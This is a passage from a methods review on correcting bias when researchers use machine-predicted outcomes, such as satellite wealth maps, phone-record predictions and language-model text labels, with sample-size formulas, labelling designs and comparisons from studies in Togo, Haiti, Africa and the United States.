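Here u is the part of the prediction error that X does not explain. Halving the detectable bias takes four times as many labels.

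Detecting a bias of 0.025 took more than 2,500 labelled points in the roads simulation by Gordon and colleagues. The formula implies a typical prediction error of roughly 0.2 in that simulation, eight times the bias.

For the wealth map, suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 10 points. The table gives the minimum detectable bias in points.

| Labelled villages | Half have the project | 5% have the project |
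|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| 800 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| 2,000 | 1.3 | 2.9 |

If shrinkage turns a 5-point effect into 3.75 points, the bias is 1.25 points, and detecting it requires surveying about 2,000 villages. Surveying about 500 villages would be enough to detect the 5-point effect itself, without any map. A researcher with a few hundred labels should therefore use them to correct the estimate instead of testing it for bias.

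The last column shows how the figures worsen when the treatment is rare. If only 5% of villages have the project, the researcher can survey equal numbers with and without it, which restores the figures in the middle column. Without controls, the test compares the average errors of the two groups, so sampling them at different rates requires no weights as long as the villages surveyed in each group are a random sample of that group.

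### Sample size for PPI

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* turns the variance formula for PPI with the best weight into a formula for the number of labels. Write V for Var(e_Y) / Var(X), where e_Y is the part of Y that X does not explain, and S for the effect to be detected divided by 2.8. As before, ρ² is the share of the variation in Y that the predictions explain among units with the same X. For a single slope with constant residual variance, the formula becomes

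n = [ V − S²N + √( (V − S²N)² + 4S²N · V(1 − ρ²) ) ] / (2S²)

Take a wealth study with these assumed inputs: an effect of 5 points, a residual variance of 400, the project in half the villages, predictions for 10,000 unsurveyed villages and a ρ² of 0.75. Then V is 400 / 0.25 = 1,600, S² is 3.185 and S²N is about 31,852. The formula gives

n = [ 1,600 − 31,852 + √( 30,252² + 4 · 31,852 · 400 ) ] / 6.37 ≈ 130.4

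so the researcher needs 131 surveyed villages. Without the map, the study would need V / S², or 503. The next table varies the assumptions.

| ρ² | Labels with 1,000 predictions | Labels with 10,000 predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 451 | 431 |
| 0.50 | 311 | 258 |
| 0.75 | 185 | 131 |

With a very large unlabelled sample, using predictions reduces the number of labels needed by a share of about ρ². This rule of thumb overstates the reduction when the unlabelled sample is small. In one of the paper's applications, which compared the shares of two types of pancreas cell, a model with a ρ² of 0.98 reduced the labels needed from 785 to 306. The rule would have given 16, but there were only 500 unlabelled cells.

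Another application shows why a classifier's usual accuracy measures are a poor basis for planning. A model of skin images ranked a random melanoma above a random harmless lesion 83% of the time. But only 1.8% of the images showed melanoma and ρ² was below 0.05, so using the model's predictions reduced the number of labels needed only from 1,334 to 1,296.

In simulations of a linear regression, actual power differed from the power the formula predicted by at most 8 percentage points. For estimating a mean, the formula was least accurate with fewer than about 25 labels. A wrong guess at ρ² can cause a larger error. If the researcher in the wealth example surveys 131 villages and ρ² turns out to be 0.50, power is 52% instead of 80%.

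Carlson and Dell (2025), in *A Unifying Framework for Robust and Efficient Inference with Unstructured Data*, suggest starting with a couple of hundred labels for a yes-or-no text classification and prioritizing label quality over quantity. If the estimate is too imprecise, the researcher can add labels or improve the model, whichever is cheaper.

### Labelling uncertain units more often

A random sample spends many labels on units that the model already predicts well. If a model gives a plot a probability p of having been cleared, the outcome has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.5 when p is 0.5 but only 0.1 when p is 0.01. Following a 1934 result by the statistician Jerzy Neyman, Gordon and colleagues set each unit's labelling probability in proportion to this standard deviation:

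π ∝ √(p(1 − p))

They then weight each labelled unit by 1/π, so that a plot with a 2% chance of being labelled counts as 50 plots.

The variance of the estimated average error is proportional to the sum of σ²/π over all units, where σ is the standard deviation of a unit's error and π is the unit's probability of being labelled. For a fixed expected number of labels, this sum is smallest when π is proportional to σ. For a regression slope, each unit's error is multiplied by x, measured from its mean, so the ideal probability is proportional to |x| · σ. Carlson and Dell derive the rule for a mean and note that σ is unknown before labelling, so researchers need a stand-in, such as a classifier's uncertainty or a language model's stated confidence.

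The weights prevent bias even if the stand-in is poor. R is 1 for labelled units and 0 for the others, and each unit contributes (R/π) · ν to the estimated average error. Since R averages π over repeated draws, this contribution averages ν for any positive π. A bad preliminary model only makes the choice of units to label less efficient.

Suppose a forest map's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 on 9,000 plots and 0.5 on 1,000 others, and a researcher can label about 500 plots. Each row below uses the same map with a different labelling rule.

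| Labelling rule | Labels, low-error plots | Labels, high-error plots | Variance relative to a random sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 450 | 50 | 1.00 |
| Proportional to σ | 321 | 179 | 0.57 |
| Preliminary model confuses the two groups | 489 | 11 | 3.65 |
| Half random, half proportional to σ | 385 | 115 | 0.63 |
| Half random, half from the confused model | 470 | 30 | 1.46 |

With the right σ, 500 labels are as informative as about 870 labels chosen at random. Choosing half the units at random keeps most of this gain and limits the loss from a bad model, because no unit's weight can exceed twice its weight in a random sample.

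Gordon and colleagues used this kind of sampling to choose the 2,000 pixels they labelled for their gold-mining study. They trained the preliminary model on an existing global set of labels. The creators of that set had oversampled places where they expected forest change and had not recorded the sampling probabilities. Such labels can still train a model, but a researcher cannot calculate the weights needed to use them in a correction.

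### Design-based supervised learning

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, build the weights into the outcome itself. Their method, design-based supervised learning (DSL), is meant for researchers who have a large collection of documents, a machine label for each and the means to have experts label some. It has three steps:

1. Use the expert-labelled documents and cross-fitting to train a model g that predicts Y from the machine label, X and any other data available for every document.
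2. Compute a pseudo-outcome for every document: g + (R/π) · (Y − g).
3. Use the pseudo-outcome as the dependent variable.

If a toxic comment has a prediction of 0.3 and a 10% chance of expert labelling, its pseudo-outcome is 0.3 without a label and 0.3 + 10 × 0.7 = 7.3 with one. The average over repeated draws is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 7.3 = 1, the true value. For a harmless comment with the same prediction and chance of labelling, the two values are 0.3 and −2.7, and their weighted average is 0. Any other prediction would give the same averages, so g affects only the precision. The pseudo-outcomes can lie outside the range from 0 to 1, so for a logit the researcher solves the equation that defines the coefficients instead of passing the pseudo-outcomes to a standard logit command.

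The method requires that π be known and above zero for every document. If the toxic comment had a 20% chance of being labelled but the researcher recorded 10%, its pseudo-outcome would average 1.7. If it had no chance of being labelled, its pseudo-outcome would always be 0.3, and the prediction error would remain uncorrected.

Egami and colleagues tested DSL on 17 text collections, using 100 expert labels per collection to estimate how common each category was. The table gives the bias and typical error, in percentage points, for three of the collections.

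| Task | Accuracy of machine labels | Bias, machine labels only | Coverage, machine labels only | Coverage, DSL | Typical error, DSL | Typical error, expert labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 78% | 9.0 | 1% | 96% | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| Figurative language | 64% | 5.5 | 41% | 94% | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| Toxicity | 57% | 34.8 | 0% | 95% | 4.9 | 5.0 |

DSL corrected the bias in all three, but its gain over the expert labels alone was small, especially where the machine labels were poor. In a logistic regression on 10,000 congressional bills, its typical error was 14% lower than with expert labels alone. The reduction was 31% when the language model was given five examples.

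### Labels from other places and years

Researchers often inherit labels for units that were not sampled from the study population. Carlson and Dell treat the unlabelled outcomes as missing data and give two conditions under which reweighting works. First, among units with the same values of some recorded variables, whether a unit is labelled must be unrelated to its outcome and to the model inputs. Second, every kind of unit in the study population must have some chance of being labelled.

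Suppose a map's errors bias the estimated effect of a project by +2 points in rural villages and −4 points in urban ones, and the project is equally common in both. If 80% of the study villages are rural, the overall bias is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 points. If only half the labelled villages are rural, the bias estimated from the labels is −1 point, and subtracting that moves the estimated effect in the wrong direction. Weighting rural labels by 0.8/0.5 and urban ones by 0.2/0.5 gives the correct bias of 0.8 points.

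Here the researcher has to estimate the labelling probabilities. With π̂ for the estimated probability, the bias left in a pseudo-outcome is

(π/π̂ − 1) · (average of Y − g)

If π is 0.11, π̂ is 0.10 and predictions for that kind of village are 5 points too low, the remaining bias is 0.5 points. The bias disappears if either the probability or the prediction is right. DSL works with any prediction model because the probabilities are known, so their error is zero. When the probabilities are estimated, valid confidence intervals require both the probability model and the prediction model to be reasonably accurate.

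Reweighting cannot correct for unrecorded reasons why some units were labelled and others weren't. If survey teams avoid violent areas, and villages there are poorer than their roofs and roads suggest, the labelled villages give the wrong average prediction error even after the researcher matches them to the unlabelled ones on everything visible. Song and colleagues found that every method they tested, including a regression on the labels alone, was biased when labelling depended on the missing outcome itself.

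Reweighting also fails when some units had no chance of being labelled. Some researchers label only documents that contain certain keywords and then analyse all documents, so they learn nothing about errors in the rest. Surveys from other countries or years have the same limitation, since no village in the study population could have been labelled. The researcher can still match villages by roofs, roads and population density, but then has to assume that the map's errors are the same for similar-looking villages in both places. No sampling scheme can justify this assumption about the model. Carlson and Dell warn that model performance tends to fall as data become less like the training data, so errors measured near the training surveys may understate those in a new country.

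Annotators can also create such gaps by skipping images that are hard to read. Whether an image is labelled then depends on the image itself, which has too many features to reweight on. Carlson and Dell recommend a rule that removes unreadable items from the whole study population, although the estimate then describes only the units that remain.

### Errors in the labels themselves

PPI adjusts the labels-only estimate by an amount that averages zero, so any bias in that estimate remains. Random survey noise unrelated to X only reduces precision, but errors in location can do more harm.

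The Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS) randomly shift each cluster's published coordinates to protect respondents' privacy. The shift is up to 2 kilometres in urban areas and 5 kilometres in rural ones, except for 1% of rural clusters, where it is up to 10 kilometres. The African wealth map has cells 6.7 kilometres wide, so a researcher may compare a cluster's surveyed wealth with the prediction for a neighbouring cell. The shift can also move a cluster across a project boundary. If it puts 10% of the project clusters outside the boundary and 10% of the others inside, a 5-point effect becomes 4 points in the labelled data. PPI also gives 4 points on average, however accurate the map is.

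People who label texts or images may disagree. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, simulated 50,000 documents, of which two annotators labelled 10%. Treating the annotators' majority vote as the truth left DSL with a large bias, and its 95% intervals never contained the true coefficient. Voting did not help enough because both annotators tended to mislabel the same difficult documents.

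Their solution is to have an expert settle the labels for a random part of the annotated sample and to apply the correction twice. Let m be a prediction of the expert's label A that also uses the annotators' labels. Let V be 1 for documents the expert reviewed, and τ the probability of review among annotated documents. The pseudo-outcome is

g + (R/π) · (m − g) + (R·V / (π·τ)) · (A − m)

The second term uses the annotators' labels to correct the machine's predictions, and the third uses the expert's labels to correct the annotators' labels. In the simulations, coverage was between 94% and 96%. When the annotators' labels were informative, typical errors were 10 to 17% smaller than with the expert's labels alone; otherwise, they were about the same.

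The expert also has to review some documents on which the annotators agree. Gordon and colleagues had a third person check forest labels only when the first two disagreed, a common procedure that leaves shared mistakes uncorrected. Even when the documents for review are chosen at random, the expert's judgement defines the outcome, so any bias in that judgement stays in the estimate.

### The supply of survey labels

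For wealth maps, good labels have become harder to get since the DHS lost its US funding in 2025. The Gates Foundation grant that now supports selected surveys is due to run out in mid-2028. A country without a new survey has no labels for recent years, so researchers making a correction there must assume that the map's errors have not changed since the last survey.

Older DHS clusters are only a partial substitute, because many of them were used to train the maps that the researcher needs to correct. For a recent project, the researcher may need to commission a survey. It can be much smaller than a national survey because it needs only the questions behind the wealth index. The researcher can also set and record the probability of visiting each village.

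## How naive and corrected estimates compare in real studies

Most tests of the corrections use simulated data, or real data in which researchers hid outcomes they already had. A few policy studies offer a harder test, because the researchers estimated the same effect twice, once from predicted outcomes and once from measured ones.

### Cash transfers in Togo

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the government of Togo and the charity GiveDirectly paid poor people in rural areas about 14 dollars a month for five months. In *Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces*, Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2023) tested whether phone records could replace a survey in evaluating the programme. They randomly assigned 27,673 eligible people to start receiving the money when they registered and 21,410 to wait until June 2021. In May 2021, while the second group was still waiting, interviewers completed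 9,511 usable phone surveys across the two groups.

The phone companies' records provided 824 measures of how each person used their phone, such as the number of contacts and the location of calls. Aiken and colleagues trained boosted trees to predict the survey outcomes from these measures, then compared the two groups' average predictions in a sample of 48,759 people. They left out mobile-money records because the transfers arrived as mobile money, and a model with those records could identify recipients almost perfectly. A model trained to identify recipients without those records did barely better than chance.

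The table shows results for models trained on the May 2021 survey. Effects are in standard deviations of the outcome, with standard errors in brackets.

| Outcome | Survey effect | R² of predictions | Phone-based effect | Phone-based effect, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food security | 0.064 (0.022) | 0.008 | 0.005 (0.013) | 0.06 (0.15) |
| Perceived economic status | 0.040 (0.022) | 0.008 | 0.001 (0.017) | 0.01 (0.19) |
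| Mental health | 0.072 (0.019) | 0.002 | 0.028 (0.017) | 0.63 (0.38) |
| Index of all seven outcomes | 0.061 (0.023) | 0.026 | 0.015 (0.015) | 0.09 (0.09) |

The predictions explained almost none of the variation in these outcomes, so shrinkage alone would hide the effects. The size of the standard errors suggests that Aiken and colleagues rescaled the predictions to a standard deviation of 1. If so, the shrinkage factor is the correlation between predicted and true outcomes, or about √R². For food security, this factor is 0.09, so an effect of 0.064 should appear as 0.006 if the error is non-differential. The phone-based estimate was 0.005.

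The last column shows each phone-based effect divided by √R², as linear calibration would do. For food security this gives 0.06, close to the survey's figure, but the 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.3, so the agreement is luck. Detecting the effect with these predictions would require about a million people, compared with about 7,700 for a survey, because the required sample is proportional to 1/R², which is 125 here.

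The phone-based effect on mental health was marginally significant and far larger than shrinkage could produce. The result could be due to chance, or the transfers could have changed phone use in ways the model associated with better mental health. J-PAL's *Mobile Phone Data Compared to Household Surveys to Evaluate the Impact*, a summary of the study's published version, reports positive phone-based effects on mental health (0.030) and health care access (0.031). The 2023 survey estimate for health care access was 0.010 and not significant, so a researcher with only the phone records would have drawn the wrong conclusions about which outcomes improved.

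Aiken and colleagues also tried a model trained on a survey from before the programme, as a researcher might if they couldn't collect outcomes afterwards. With this model, the estimated effects on food security and perceived status were slightly negative and not significant, but daily consumption, as estimated from household characteristics, showed a significant fall of 0.7 cents. The May survey showed no such fall, though its standard error of 1.2 cents was too large to rule out one this small. Cash is unlikely to have made people poorer, so prediction error related to the treatment is a more plausible explanation.

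### Why the phone records missed the effects

Phone-based predictions had worked well enough in Togo for the government to use them to choose recipients. Aiken and colleagues give several reasons why the predictions failed to measure the programme's effects.

Everyone in the trial came from the 100 poorest cantons (small administrative areas), and the phone-based model had predicted that they consumed less than $1.25 a day. Selecting people by predicted consumption removed much of the variation that phone records could explain. The R² for consumption was 0.049 in the trial, compared with 0.143 in the earlier survey, which covered phone users of all income levels in these cantons.

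This does not explain why food security and perceived economic status were hard to predict in both surveys. Much of the information in phone records is about where people live, and consumption varied 8 to 15 times as much between cantons as within them. For the other outcomes, the ratio was only 1.3 to 2.1. Phone records may also reflect lasting wealth, such as owning a smartphone, better than a few months of easier access to food.

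The survey was accurate enough to detect the effects, so survey noise was probably not the main problem. The transfers increased the number of days recipients used their phones by 0.064 standard deviations and their number of contacts by 0.033 standard deviations. These changes were small, and a model can predict a gain in food security from them only to the extent that phone use and food security are related in its training data. Training on changes in phone use, or on only two weeks of records, did not help.

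The relation between phone use and welfare also shifted over time. When Aiken and colleagues applied the earlier model to records from the programme period, its R² for consumption was 0.030, compared with 0.049 for the model trained on the later survey.

The published version, *Estimating impact with surveys versus digital traces* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2025), adds that combining the predictions with outcomes measured after the programme gives effects similar to the survey's. This is expected of prediction-powered inference (PPI), but with predictions this weak, the survey supplies nearly all the information. Predictions for the other 39,000 people would improve the food-security estimate about as much as adding 60 interviews to the 9,511, according to the variance formula for PPI with the best weight.

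### Haiti and the satellite studies

*Probing the limits of mobile phone metadata for poverty prediction* (Barriga-Cabanillas, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2025) evaluated emergency cash transfers in Haiti using a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just above and just below an eligibility cut-off. The study found positive and significant effects on household spending in survey data, but no significant effects on spending predicted from phone records. The predictions were much less accurate for total and food spending than for wealth, particularly among the eligible rural communities, which were similar to one another.

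A four-country comparison described on a World Bank blog found the same pattern. Predictions from phone data were more accurate for stable measures such as wealth than for income, food security or mental health, and they were most accurate in samples that included both rural and urban areas. Phone-based predictions are therefore less accurate in an evaluation of a small transfer to poor villagers, because the population is homogeneous and the outcome is short-term.

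Satellite-based estimates in the Kenyan cash-transfer trial and the Ugandan electricity study came closer to survey results than the phone-based estimates in Togo did. But the Kenyan programme gave each household 1,000 dollars, enough for a new building or roof. The Togolese transfers totalled about 70 dollars, and their effects on food and mental health may not have been as detectable in phone records.

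### Gold mining and forest loss in Africa

The gold-mining study that Gordon and colleagues re-examined found an effect using an outcome map, but prediction error may have produced that effect. The 2025 study, by Girard, Molina-Millán and Vic, divided Africa into cells half a degree wide and counted the pixels in each cell where a global map showed forest loss each year. The regressor was the cell's geological suitability for gold multiplied by the previous year's world gold price. With fixed effects for each cell and each country-year, the regression compares how forest loss changed in suitable and unsuitable places when the price changed.

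Gordon and colleagues first repeated the regression with the map's values for 50,000 randomly chosen pixels. They then used historical images to label 2,000 of these pixels by hand, 400 where the map showed forest loss and 1,600 where it did not. The table gives the change in a pixel's probability of losing its forest for each one-unit increase in the regressor.

| Estimate | Coefficient | Standard error or 95% interval |
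|---|---|---|
| Original study, rescaled to pixels | 0.00094 | SE 0.00014 |
| Naive, 50,000 pixels | 0.0018 | SE 0.0004 |
| Bias, 2,000 labelled pixels | 0.0013 | SE 0.0050 |
| Corrected, published map | 0.00078 | −0.0070 to 0.0083 |
| Corrected, debiased predictions | 0.00068 | −0.0049 to 0.0080 |
| Debiased predictions without correction | 0.00010 | SE 0.00002 |

Subtracting the estimated bias from the naive estimate gives 0.0005, with an interval of about −0.009 to 0.010. The corrected estimates in the table use a weight on the predictions, as in PPI++, which makes the interval about a fifth narrower.

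The corrected results neither confirm nor refute the original finding. With the published map, the corrected interval includes zero, the original estimate and the naive estimate. It also includes a reduction in forest loss almost four times the naive effect and an increase more than four times that effect. The point estimate fell by more than half, but that change is small compared with its uncertainty. Detecting a true effect of 0.0018 would take more than 50,000 labelled pixels, assuming the standard error falls with the square root of the number of labels.

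The labels provide so little precision partly because forest loss is rare. Each of the 1,600 pixels from places without a mapped loss represents about 30 pixels on average, so a few missed losses can change the estimated bias considerably. The labels also contain errors, especially in the early years, when annotators often had only coarse images.

The debiased predictions came from a model trained with the covariance penalty. Gordon and colleagues write that these predictions made the interval 19% narrower, but the widths they report fall from 0.0153 to 0.0129, a reduction of 16%. Rounding does not explain the difference. They probably divided the change by the narrower width, which gives 19%. The gain is real only if no labelled pixel's prediction came from a model trained on that pixel.

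The last row of the table shows why a model trained to avoid bias still needs correction. Its standard error ignores the uncertainty from training the model to predict forest loss on only 2,000 labelled pixels. The estimate is 18 times smaller than the naive one, and its interval, 0.00007 to 0.00014, excludes every other estimate in the table. It appears about 200 times as precise as the corrected estimate from the same predictions. Gordon and colleagues themselves call it overly precise.

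### Regressions on environmental maps

A correction can be much more precise when the map is accurate and the outcome is common. Lu, Kluger and colleagues (2024), in *Regression coefficient estimation from remote sensing maps*, applied PPI to four regressions:

| Outcome | Regressors | Area | Labelled points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deforestation, 2000–2015 (logit) | Distance from roads and rivers, elevation, slope | Brazilian Amazon | 1,386 |
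| Tree cover, 2021 | Aridity, elevation, slope | Mainland United States | 983 |
| Housing price | Income, night lights, road length | Mainland United States | 500 |
| Forest cover, 2010 | Elevation, population | Mainland United States | 500 |

For forest cover, Lu and colleagues could compare the estimates with the true coefficient. Forest cover decreases with elevation, and a regression on 67,968 mapped points underestimated the strength of this relationship. Its interval was the narrowest of the three but did not contain the true coefficient. The intervals from PPI and from the 500 labels alone both contained it, and the PPI interval was much narrower. Lu and colleagues then drew 100 different sets of 500 labels. The PPI and labels-only estimates both centred on the true coefficient, and the PPI estimates varied less.

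In the best case across their applications, PPI was as precise as a regression on 17 times as many labels. The formula for the limit on PPI's gain implies that the predictions in that case explained at least 94% of the variation that matters for the coefficient. But in the housing-price regression that Song and colleagues ran with the same three regressors, predictions from a model trained on 23,000 separate labels narrowed the interval by only 8%, equivalent to adding about 18% more labels.

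Lu and colleagues recommend that mapmakers publish a random sample of labelled points kept out of training. Users could then correct their regressions without collecting their own labels. This would help most in studies that cover the whole map. If a mapmaker held out 1,000 survey clusters across 36 African countries, a study of a single country would have about 28 of them on average.

### Labels from language models

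A researcher who wants valid intervals needs a correction, but with few labels, the corrected estimate can be further from the truth than the naive one. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) compares PPI with design-based supervised learning (DSL) on texts labelled by language models, as the number of expert labels increases. In theory both methods converge to the true value, but that does not show how they perform with the number of labels researchers can usually afford. The benchmark found that choosing between them involves a trade-off between bias and variance, so neither is best in every study.

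Part of the trade-off may come from the second model that DSL trains on the expert labels. This model can make the estimate more precise, but it is unstable when there are few labels. The simplest form of PPI does not train one.

The same trade-off applies to whether to correct at all. In the text collections that Egami and colleagues tested, DSL with 100 expert labels had a typical error of 4.3 percentage points for misinformation, while the uncorrected labels had a bias of 9.0 points. If the typical error falls with the square root of the number of labels, DSL needs about 23 expert labels to be more accurate than the uncorrected labels for misinformation, and about 50 for figurative language. For toxicity, where the machine labels were far more biased, almost any number of expert labels would be enough.

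The gold-mining study is probably below this threshold. If the map's bias is 0.0013, the typical error is about 0.0014 for the naive estimate and almost 0.004 for the corrected estimate. But a researcher can't choose the naive estimate on these grounds, because the labels are also consistent with a bias several times as large. The naive interval excludes zero, but it is calculated as if the map had no bias.

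### Estimates side by side

The table below lists these comparisons and three from earlier sections, with standard errors in brackets. In the Togolese study and the two policy studies by Proctor and colleagues, the corrected estimates use some of the same measured outcomes as the benchmark, which makes agreement more likely. The aid-project row, from Pettersson and colleagues, shows the slope from regressing estimated differences between places on surveyed differences, not an effect of aid.

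| Outcome | Naive estimate | Corrected estimate | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food security, Togo | 0.005 (0.013) | Similar to the survey | 0.064 (0.022) |
| Household spending, Haiti | Not significant | None | Positive and significant |
| Forest loss and gold mining, Africa | 0.0018 (0.0004) | 0.0008 (about 0.004) | None |
| Forest cover and elevation, United States | Too close to zero | Interval contains the true value | Negative |
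| Fine-particle pollution, United States | −0.52 (0.18) | −0.82 (0.22) | −1.03 (0.27) |
| Forest loss and blacklisting, Brazil | −0.50 (0.11) | −0.42 (0.39) | −0.40 (0.10) |
| Wealth near aid projects, Africa (slope) | 0.958 | 0.998 | 1 |
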